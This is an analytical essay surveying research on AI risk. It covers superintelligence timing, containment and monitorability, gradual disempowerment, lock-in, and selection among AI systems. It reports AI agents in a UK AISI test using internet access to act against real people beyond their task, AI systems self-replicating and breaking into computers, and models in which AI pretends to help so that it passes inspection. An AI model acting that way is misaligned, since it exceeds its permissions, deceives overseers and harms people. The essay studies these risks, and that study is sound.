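Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) focuses on longer life and considers only people alive today. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die.

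In his basic model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone immediately, then launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

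This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67 per cent.

The highest acceptable risk is also lower for people who care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years and one of 40 years counts as about 18, so it falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

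Bostrom also allows for each extra year being worth slightly less than the one before. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining life or die immediately. He uses a γ of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics, which makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is a bad bet. But 1,400 years is still worth about 14 times as much as 40, and the highest acceptable risk, without discounting, is 93 per cent. For diminishing value to make that figure much lower, the value of extra years would have to level off much faster. Bostrom considers the view that a life is "full" at around 70, but thinks it seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

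The basic model compares launching now with never launching. People could instead wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5 per cent of people die each year from other causes. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the death rate before launch, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls, expressed as a continuous rate. The table applies this formula to a system that starts with a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone.

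| Fall in risk each year | Launch when the risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Delaying superintelligence is pointless if safety improves too slowly, and only a short delay is needed if it improves very fast. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system and use it in safety research. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, depending on the results of safety tests. A longer wait would make sense if medicine greatly slowed ageing without superintelligence.

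The best launch date also differs between people. People who are old, ill or poor generally benefit from an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom says that none of this is a policy recommendation, partly because a badly designed pause could move AI development into secret military programmes or become permanent.

### Objections to the timing argument

In his formula, Bostrom assumes that people die if superintelligence goes wrong. If they could instead end up with lives worse than death, the acceptable risk would be lower. Suppose failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as success would be good. The condition would become (1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 1,400 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 to about 49 per cent.

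In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to leave out future generations. Bostrom says openly that he leaves them out, and he defers the perspective that includes them to later work. Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for what he chooses to publish first, since policymakers may act on it before the later work appears.

How much a delay in developing superintelligence matters depends heavily on whether we count only people alive today or all future lives. In Bostrom's model, about 22 per cent of people alive today would die during a ten-year delay. On Ord's figures, the same delay would put only about two billionths of the accessible universe out of reach. Someone who cares about all future lives, and thinks value grows in proportion to resources, should therefore accept the delay even if it makes extinction only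 very slightly less likely. Bostrom made this argument in 2003.

Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess that a survey could test. Some people might change their minds after thinking about how likely they are to die anyway. But many also care about grandchildren who haven't been born yet, and Bostrom's model counts concern for others only if they are already alive.

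Häggström's last objection is that even if a gamble would increase everyone's life expectancy, it doesn't follow that a company or government may take it on their behalf without their consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, however good the odds. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

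## Whether people can keep control, and whether control can become permanent

Jones and Bostrom assign a number to the risk from superintelligence and ask whether it is worth taking. The actual risk depends on whether people can control what they build. If they can, they could rule out some of the worst outcomes, such as an indifferent AI using up the planet. But control only rules out what the people in control don't want, so the remaining range of outcomes depends on who those people are and whether anyone can replace them.

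### The containment theorem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that nobody can write a program that reliably keeps a superintelligence from doing harm. They grant that people might define harm perfectly in a programming language. But a guard program would still have to determine, for any program and input, whether running it would harm humans, and block it only if it would. The guard would also have to reach a correct answer every time.

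The argument relies on the halting problem. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. If such a program existed, you could write a second program that used it to predict whether the second program itself would stop, and then did the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

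1. Take any program T and any input. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone.
2. Write a new program that runs T and, if T stops, does something that harms humans.
3. The new program harms humans if T stops, and otherwise harms nobody.
4. A checker that could tell whether the new program is harmful could therefore tell whether T stops.
5. No checker can do that for every T and every input, so no perfect harm checker exists.

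For example, T might check each even number greater than 2 in turn and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To tell whether the new program is harmful, the checker would have to determine whether such a number exists. It would also have to settle every other mathematical claim that a program can test one number at a time.

This proves that no checker works for all programs. To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, that the world could supply any of those programs as input, and that at least one of the superintelligence's possible actions would harm people. Predicting what it will do would then be as hard as predicting what every program will do. By similar reasoning, no procedure can tell for every program whether it is superintelligent, though people could still recognise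 a superintelligence from its achievements.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies to phone apps as well. Nobody can prove that opening an app won't eventually lead to nuclear war, but people use their phones every day and are right not to worry. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this, but reply that we can't assume a superintelligence would be as safe in practice, partly because systems that learn are harder to predict.

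The proof also assumes that the guard must allow every harmless program, and the contradiction disappears without that requirement. A guard that blocks everything it can't prove safe will never let a harmful program through, as long as its definition of harm and its model of the world are correct. It will also block many harmless programs, so the question is how much useful work people would have to give up.

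Engineers already use this approach, known as formal verification, for critical software such as train scheduling. They keep the program simple enough to prove that it behaves correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues think this can't work for a superintelligence, because a system that could help with epidemics or climate change would need to take in too much information about the world. That may be right, but it is a judgement about verification methods and doesn't follow from the theorem.

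One of their own examples shows that people can sometimes settle individual cases of a problem that has no general solution. A "busy beaver" is the simple program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no general method can identify one. Among programs with five internal states, the best candidate stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved that about 40 others would run forever. In 2024 an online group of professionals and amateurs finished the remaining cases and proved that the candidate holds the record. Working case by case has limits, though. By 2016, the record for six states was already more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

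A guard may not need to predict everything in advance either. It could watch a system as it runs and stop it just before it does something harmful. With the program in the proof, the guard could wait for T to stop and then block the next step. A superintelligence would be much harder to guard against, because it might cause harm through thousands of steps that each look harmless, or act too fast for the guard to follow. Whether such a guard would work is a practical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

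### How well people can oversee AI in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has been testing how well people can oversee the most advanced AI systems. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's "monitorability" as how well we can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A common method is to have a second AI review the first one's actions and written reasoning, and block anything dangerous.

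AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, which is worrying. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, examines how people's ability to oversee AI could get worse as AI becomes more capable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports that in the institute's later tests of new models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

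In August, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It was ready to resume most testing by October. Other organisations had similar incidents.

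The incident shows that people don't fully control even today's AI, which is far from superintelligent. It also shows that they can notice and correct a failure, at least when it is limited and visible. If monitoring keeps getting harder as AI becomes more capable, this kind of trial and error will become less reliable as mistakes become more serious. Researchers could reverse that trend by finding better methods, but a few months of test results can't show whether they will.

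### Losing control without a takeover

Even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, humanity as a whole could still lose control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, governments and culture serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

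In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose business to those that don't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make them easier to replace. Owning shares might not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that England's landowners had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

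Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. Suppose a country's income is 100, workers earn 60 of it, and the government taxes all income at 30 per cent. Workers pay 18 of the 30 it collects, or 60 per cent. Now suppose AI makes the economy ten times larger, but the workers' share of income falls to 5 per cent. They earn 50 and pay 15 in tax, almost as much as before, but that is only 5 per cent of the 300 the government now collects.

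Countries that live on oil revenue give some idea of what might follow. Kulveit and colleagues note that their governments can take less notice of citizens because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But these governments still need human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with AI soldiers might not face such refusals.

Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which has limited the harm any ideology could do. If AI systems can also hold and spread ideas, an ideology could survive without human followers and become far more harmful. Culture might also become less responsive to people without harming them directly. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the Indigenous cultures of North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states.

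Some governments in history have been monstrous, but all of them relied on people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet those people's basic needs. In practice, this dependence has limited how bad things could get, and AI could remove that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and culture may not keep each other in check, because fixing one can weaken another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people no longer need a job, but they now rely on a government that doesn't depend on them anymore.

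### Whether people would respond

A gradual loss of control would give people time to notice and resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue without interruption. But people who lose their jobs can still vote, and the economy would still need many workers for years. People might interrupt AI progress by striking, electing governments that restrict AI, or refusing to buy from companies that use it.

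Kulveit and colleagues reply that people might not see anything to resist. They could lose power relative to AI while the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve. Those who did resist would also be at a disadvantage. A country that restricted AI might fall behind one that didn't, and AI companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They also suggest measuring the problem, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. But they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly temporary fixes, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

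Norway is a more hopeful example than most oil states. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is one, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government gains a new source of income. However, Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in its army, so it has never faced the situation where a government doesn't need its citizens for any of these things.

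The timing of people's response may therefore matter more than whether they respond. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, but laws passed during that time might last after employers stop needing workers. UK AISI's pause shows that an institution can stop and fix a problem quickly, but the institute doesn't sell AI and had no customers to lose. A company or a country with rivals would find it harder.

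### Control by a few people

Power could also end up with a small group of people. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways someone could use AI to seize it. AI systems could be secretly or openly loyal to one person. Better surveillance could stop any opposition from forming. Or developers could succeed in making AI pursue the goals they choose, and choose bad ones. So solving the alignment problem wouldn't be enough for a good outcome, and could make a coup easier by giving its leader an army that never disobeys.

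Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) predicts that if AI starts to improve very quickly, one country or alliance will become far more powerful than all the others. A six-month lead makes a country's AI systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Rule by one person could lead to almost any outcome, as the example of the immortal dictator showed. The ruler might even give up power. But Forethought thinks extremely bad outcomes are more likely than if an average person ruled, because cruelty is linked to the pursuit of power. A dictator also never has to defend their moral views to anyone who disagrees.

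Concentrating power makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose one person in 100 would use absolute power to torture people forever. If a randomly chosen person rules the world, there is a 1 per cent chance that the whole future is hellish and a 99 per cent chance that none of it is. If 1,000 randomly chosen people each rule a separate territory of equal size, about ten will be hellish. The expected hellish share of the future is 1 per cent in both cases, but only the single ruler could make all of it hellish. With many rulers, the other rulers might also be able to rescue the victims, unless territories are too easy to defend.

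### How a regime could become permanent

A permanent dictatorship might shape the distant future just as much as extinction would, though people often assume that extinction is the only event this century whose effects could last forever. Forethought thinks extinction may be less final than it seems. By its rough guesses, there is at least an even chance that another species would eventually evolve to build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, there would be about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. That leaves at most a 25 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.5) that our part of the universe would stay empty.

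Forethought draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of society as locked in at a certain moment if its long-run fate was very uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. The society could keep changing in other ways. For example, whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world might make a lasting difference even if the winner's form of government later changes completely.

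Suppose a dominant country wants its constitution to last forever. It could train an AI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It could then require every military and police robot to obey the constitution, and have the AI stop anyone from building robots that don't. It would keep copies of the AI in several places in case some were destroyed.

This differs from passing on a tradition because the copying is exact. Each generation of people understands a text a little differently, but computers can compare copies and correct errors. Suppose the AI takes up ten trillion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing each day. Every day, a program compares all the copies and resets any bit that differs from the majority. An error survives only if most copies of the same bit change on the same day.

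| Number of copies | Average time between surviving errors |
|---|---|
| 3 | 48 minutes |
| 5 | 27 years |
| 7 | 8 million years |
| 9 | 2 trillion years |

With seven copies, for example, at least four have to change at once. There are 35 ways to choose four copies out of seven, so the expected number of surviving errors per day is about 35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴ × 10¹³, or 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This assumes that errors are independent, but a saboteur or a software fault could change every copy at once.

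An AI that keeps learning will change even if it is copied perfectly. The country could restart the original AI from time to time and ask it to check whether its successors still had the right goals. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution.

Rulers would no longer have to die either. Forethought imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and then filled the government, police and army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep a human ruler in power. Rulers who feared changing their minds might be able to alter their own brains or software to prevent it.

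Most of the minds in such a society would probably be AI, and their makers could choose what those minds want. A dictator could create citizens who would never want to rebel, and so wouldn't need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, people might design the next generation to share their own moral views. Forethought worries that this would end moral progress, if that progress depends on new generations thinking differently from their parents.

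Two or more powers could achieve something similar by agreeing on a treaty and having AI enforce it. In space, control might become permanent without an agreement. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. If governments auctioned them instead, whoever was richest at the time could keep that advantage forever.

Lock-in can sometimes be good. A treaty that permanently prevented war, or a constitution that permanently banned torture, would limit how bad the future could get. But locking in only a few basic rules might lead step by step to locking in much more, and those first rules would be just as hard to change if they turned out to be wrong.

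### What could still break it

Many attempts to make a social order permanent have failed. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died a few years later, and her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass. The Nazis promised an empire that would last a thousand years, but it lasted 12. Some people conclude that no state of society can be permanent.

Forethought answers that change in the past doesn't guarantee change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. Past rulers failed to make their control permanent because they died, couldn't choose what the next generation would believe, and faced rebels, foreign enemies and new inventions. Advanced AI might remove all these obstacles, including new inventions once a civilisation has discovered everything it can. Some past attempts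 at permanent change also succeeded. The Catholic Church set out to destroy Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France, in 1209, and by 1350 it had disappeared from Europe. This example shows that people can destroy a belief permanently, but making one last forever is harder because it has to survive every later challenge.

A regime wouldn't need all this technology from the start. It might be secure for only ten years at first, but use that time to secure the next 20 years, and then use those to secure the next 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each. The first 20 periods would last more than ten million years in total, and the regime would have a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving them all. If each period stayed at ten years instead, it would have only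 an even chance of lasting 135 years.

The result is very sensitive to the chance of surviving each period. If that chance were 80 per cent instead of 95, the regime would have about a 1 per cent chance of lasting through all 20. It is also unclear why later periods, which are far longer, would be no more dangerous than earlier ones. The regime's yearly risk of collapse would have to fall as fast as the periods grew. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, lists this as a weak point of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

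Some of the proposed mechanisms might also make a regime less stable. One reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a LessWrong post about these ideas, thought that designing new beings and modifying oneself would lead to instability. This is plausible if many people design minds for their own purposes, because minds could soon vary more than ever and society might change in ways nobody chose. One all-powerful ruler who controlled the design of every new mind could avoid this by making them all loyal.

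Even a perfect copy of the original goals may not be enough. A constitution written this century might give no clear answer to questions that arise a million years later, and asking the original AI wouldn't help if it had never encountered anything similar. The regime might also preserve a mistake in its goals, or aliens with better weapons could defeat it. And a ruler who could change the system might decide to, which is why Forethought treats dictatorship as a lasting influence on the future without assuming it would fix one particular outcome.

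A would-be permanent ruler also needs to be sure that the AI enforcing the constitution has the goals they gave it. Developers face the same problem today, and UK AISI's tests suggest it is getting harder. A ruler who can't solve it might lose power to that AI. Better oversight would therefore make an AI takeover less likely, but it would also make it easier for a few people to keep control forever.

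## How AI and natural systems together could fix the outcome

An outcome can become permanent without any person or AI choosing it, through the way AI systems, people and the natural world affect each other. Gradual disempowerment is one of several ways this could happen.

### Two small models

Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. The first draw changes the red share from a half to either a third or two-thirds, but the thousandth changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles towards a fixed value, but before the first draw, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

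The economist W. Brian Arthur used models like this to study increasing returns, where a product becomes more attractive as more people use it. If a colour's chance of being drawn rises faster than its share, one colour takes over almost the whole urn, and early luck can determine which. Something similar could happen with AI, because a system with more users brings in more money and data, which its developer can use to improve it and attract still more users. Luck could then help determine which AI system, with which values, most of the world relies on.

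A system has hysteresis if it doesn't return to its old state when the pressure that changed it goes away. As an illustration, suppose a clear lake turns green with algae when pollution reaches 10, and becomes clear again only when pollution falls below 4. If pollution rises briefly to 11 and then drops to 7, the lake stays green. A neighbouring lake where pollution has never gone above 7 is still clear, even though both lakes now receive the same amount.

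Both outcomes can be reversed. If 7 of the urn's 10 balls are red, adding 4 blue ones makes the colours equal, but if 700 of 1,000 are red, it takes 400. People can clear the lake by reducing pollution below 4. The change is permanent only if nobody can do that, or if a species the lake needs has died out in the meantime.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between armies will make AI systems evolve, and that evolution usually favours selfish behaviour. Natural selection happens, with or without genes, whenever individuals differ, some kinds leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble the originals.

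In one of Hendrycks's imagined examples, most companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, but a few tell them only not to get caught. The second kind has more options, so it tends to do better, and other companies copy it. Managers also stop checking their agents' work after months without a mistake, because checking is slow. Ruthless AI can therefore spread even if nobody wants it to. Calling these agents "selfish" describes how they behave and doesn't imply that they have feelings.

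A small advantage is enough for agents that follow the looser rule to become the majority. If they start as 1 per cent of all agents, and each round of copying increases their number by 10 per cent relative to the others, this takes 49 rounds, or about four years at one round a month. Hendrycks thinks the rounds could eventually be so short that millions or billions of AI generations pass within a human lifetime.

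Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they don't think this makes selfish AI likely. They compare AI to domestic animals. Breeders chose which dogs had puppies, partly for their docility, and developers likewise decide which AI systems to copy. Developers can also redesign a system completely or borrow ideas from a rival, whereas wild species mostly change through small variations passed from parents to offspring. Competition between companies doesn't have to favour dangerous products either. Aircraft makers compete hard, but an airline won't buy a plane that is likely to crash.

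This reply works only while people control which systems get copied and can tell which ones are safe. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* summarises a 2026 paper that separates "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection happens in an open environment. Both sides agree that an ecosystem of freely evolving AI systems would be very dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how safe breeding would be.

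*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong because people can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if an AI fails disastrously in one task in a million, there is a 90 per cent chance that 100,000 tests will reveal no failures. If the AI then performs a billion tasks, it will fail about 1,000 times.

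In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have nearly always worked this way, since they knew nothing about genetics. That is true, but a badly bred dog can do only limited damage. He also argues that AI "deception" doesn't serve the AI's own interests, because whether it gets copied in future doesn't depend on anyone believing it. But if companies copy the agents that earn the most, an agent that successfully deceives customers will get copied more.

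AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments. Müller and colleagues cite one experiment where systems did so without explicit prompting, and another where systems broke into other computers to do it, but they accept that evolution didn't produce this behaviour. A population of AI systems evolving outside human control is still a conjecture.

Despite their disagreement, Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and thinks people will need tame AI systems to hunt down any wild ones. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, Müller's group wants complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction, partly because AI can pass on what it has learned and so evolve much faster than living things. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026)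 adds that regulators can't enforce such a rule until someone defines measurable signs that a system can evolve.

### A model of humans and AI evolving together

Selection could also favour AI that helps people. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat humans kindly because they would depend on us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when this would be true.

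The AI population in the model consists of lineages, such as all the copies of one company's AI. Each copy can either spend all its resources on making more copies or use some of them to help people. Lo and Zhao call the second choice "aligned", whatever the AI's motives. Copies inherit how often they tend to help. Now and then a shock, such as a software fault or a power failure, hits every copy in a lineage at once. Humans then repair some of the copies and try to choose those that have been helpful.

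Helping therefore works like insurance. The table follows a lineage through 19 normal generations and one shock. In this example, helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources, humans repair all the helpful copies and no others, and the lineage can't repair itself. A lineage that never helped and never suffered a shock would stay at size 1.

| How often copies help people | Size of the lineage at the end |
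|---|---|
| Always | 0.135 |
| Half the time | 0.189 |
| A tenth of the time | 0.083 |
| Never | 0 |

The lineage that helps half the time shrinks by 5 per cent in each normal generation and by half in the shock. After 19 normal generations and one shock, it is at 0.95¹⁹ × 0.5, or 0.189, of its starting size. It does better than the lineage that always helps, which loses too much in normal generations, and the lineage that never helps, which dies out in the shock.

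Over the long run, selection favours the lineage that helps with frequency

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shock in each generation, and c is the fraction of resources that helping uses. People repair a helpful copy with probability s, the accuracy of human repair, and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The lineage's ability to repair itself divided by humans' ability to repair it is h. If the formula gives a negative number, selection favours no helping. The next table uses p = 0.05 and c = 0.10.

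| Accuracy of human repair (s) | AI self-repair relative to human repair (h) | How often selection favours helping |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0 | 45% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 70% | 0 | Never |
| 95% | 0.2 | 24% |
| 95% | 0.5 | Never |

So AI has to depend on people, and people have to be good at telling helpful AI from unhelpful AI. If they can't tell the difference, they will also repair copies that haven't helped. Humans could encourage helping by rewarding it in normal times too. If the extra reward makes up for what AI loses by helping, selection favours AI that always helps.

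These conditions may not last. A lineage could put resources into repairing itself, and once that protects it better than spending the same resources on helping people, selection abruptly switches to favouring no helping. The AI population could also outgrow people's ability to repair it. If the number of copies doubles and human repair capacity stays the same, each copy can expect half as much repair, so h doubles. In the table's fifth row, that would raise h from 0.2 to 0.4 and cut helping from 24 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

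People might also stop checking which AI systems are helpful. Checking takes effort, and if everyone benefits from it equally, those who leave it to others do better. In the model, people inherit their willingness to check, so the checkers gradually die out. This is one of the model's less realistic parts, since a government could tax everyone and pay inspectors.

Even if selection favours AI that helps people some of the time, that may not be enough for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity makes the human population grow and other AI activity makes it shrink, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people. If the two kinds of activity are equally powerful and their influence has no limit, AI has to help more than half the time. Selection for helping 45 per cent of the time would then lead to human extinction if AI could outgrow people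 without human help.

If AI can't repair itself at all, it can't wipe people out in this model. As the human population shrinks, fewer AI copies survive each shock, until the AI population collapses and people can recover. But once AI can grow fast enough without human help, the two populations can enter a feedback loop. More people can repair more AI, which makes helping people more worthwhile for AI, which leads to more people. The loop can also run in reverse until no people are left.

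As with the urn, early chance events can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran one version of the model 1,000 times with the same starting point but different random shocks. Within ten human generations, humans had won the race in 52 per cent of the runs. In the two runs they describe in detail, humans flourished in the one with five shocks in the first human generation and declined in the one with only one. The shocks slowed the growth of AI, which gave the human population time to grow and make helping worthwhile.

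Humans can also punish unhelpful AI by restricting how much it gets copied, but severe punishment can backfire. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping uses 10 per cent of an AI's resources, pretending to help uses 15 per cent, and inspectors misjudge 10 per cent of the AI systems that don't pretend. If an AI that fails inspection loses 90 per cent of its copies, honest AI keeps 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9), or about 82 per cent of its potential growth. AI that pretends keeps 85 per cent, because it always passes, so selection favours pretending. Selection favours honest helping only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. If better inspection cut the error rate to 5 per cent, honest helping would do better than pretending even under the maximum penalty.

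Good behaviour may also disappear after the controls end. If helping uses 5 per cent of resources and people no longer favour helpful AI, then after 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful to unhelpful systems falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value.

These results are not forecasts. Lo and Zhao say the quantities in the model are hard to estimate and that their thresholds are theoretical conditions. The model also assumes that unhelpful AI activity reduces the human population, so its results are not evidence that this is true. In most of the results AI adapts instantly, but in three cases they simulated, it typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to approach the favoured behaviour. At 25 years per generation, that is at least 300 years, which would give people a long time to change the rules.

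### Whether machines would make Earth unliveable

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a much stronger claim, which they call substrate-needs convergence. They argue that any AI able to maintain and reproduce its own machinery would eventually change the environment to suit that machinery, in ways that would kill living things. They think this would happen even if the AI started with good goals.

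Landry and Ellen argue that a self-sustaining system of machines has to keep making new parts, because machines wear out. The parts and the software will vary a little, and any variation that happens to help them last or spread will become more common. Machines and living things also need different conditions. Damp air and oxygen corrode metal, for example, so machines might last longer in an atmosphere that people couldn't breathe. The AI would have to notice and correct every change toward such conditions, forever, but they don't think any system could predict all the effects of its own parts on the world.

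One reply is that selection needs variation, and error correction can remove almost all of it. If an AI kept seven copies of its software and checked them daily, a random error might survive only once in millions of years. A single AI that controlled everything would also have no rivals, so selection might have nothing to act on.

But variation can also come from sources other than copying errors. An AI that learns changes itself on purpose, and new hardware may behave in unexpected ways even if its design hasn't changed. Comparing copies shows whether two files differ, but not whether a new factory process will slowly poison the soil. Even a single AI has many parts, and some of them could spread at the expense of the whole, as cancer cells do in a body.

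People survive most potential cancers because the immune system destroys them, and an AI could have a similar defence against dangerous variants. The longer this defence has to work, the more reliable it would need to be. If one dangerous variant appears each year and the AI stops 99.9 per cent of them, the chance that it stops every one for 1,000 years is only 37 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). For a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all for a million years, it could miss no more than about one in 100 million. This assumes that a single miss is fatal, but the AI might still catch a variant after it had begun to spread.

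Substrate-needs convergence is a conjecture. The strongest part of the argument is that a safeguard has to keep working for as long as the machinery exists. The weakest is the step from "some variation will always remain" to "the result will be lethal", because the variation might be too small or too slow to matter, or the AI might correct its effects faster than they build up. An AI that kept people alive for ten million years before losing control would still have made the future far better.

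### AI and the physical environment

AI could damage the environment much sooner through the resources it uses. Data centres need electricity, water and land, and their chips need mined materials. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that humanity has already crossed seven of the nine "planetary boundaries", which are estimates of how much pressure Earth's natural systems can safely take.

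O'Neill and colleagues report that over 80 per cent of studies describe AI's effects on the environment as positive, but that most of these studies look at AI as a tool for solving a specific problem and leave out the rebound effect, in which people respond to greater efficiency by producing and consuming more. If AI halved the energy needed to make each product but the economy grew fivefold, total energy use would rise to two and a half times its original level. For this reason, O'Neill and colleagues think explosive economic growth could be catastrophic. They propose caps on total resource use, which would still work if efficiency improved.

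How much damage growth does depends on where the energy comes from, but almost all the energy machines use ends up as heat, so even clean energy would warm the planet if its use grew enough. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, including what power stations and engines waste. This is about a sixtieth of 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. If energy use grew by 10 per cent a year, it would reach 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight in about 43 years, and the heat alone would then warm the planet more than half as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels add less heat, because much of the light they collect would have warmed the ground anyway, and an advanced AI could move its industry into space. But an AI that cared only about growth would have no reason to stop at a level that suited people.

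An ecological tipping point is a level of pressure beyond which a natural system changes into a different state. The change often shows hysteresis, meaning that returning the pressure to that level does not reverse the change. When an ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air, which makes it melt faster. It may not grow back until the climate is cooler than it was when the melting began. Fast economic growth followed by a clean-up could therefore leave permanent damage, even if pollution returned to its earlier level.

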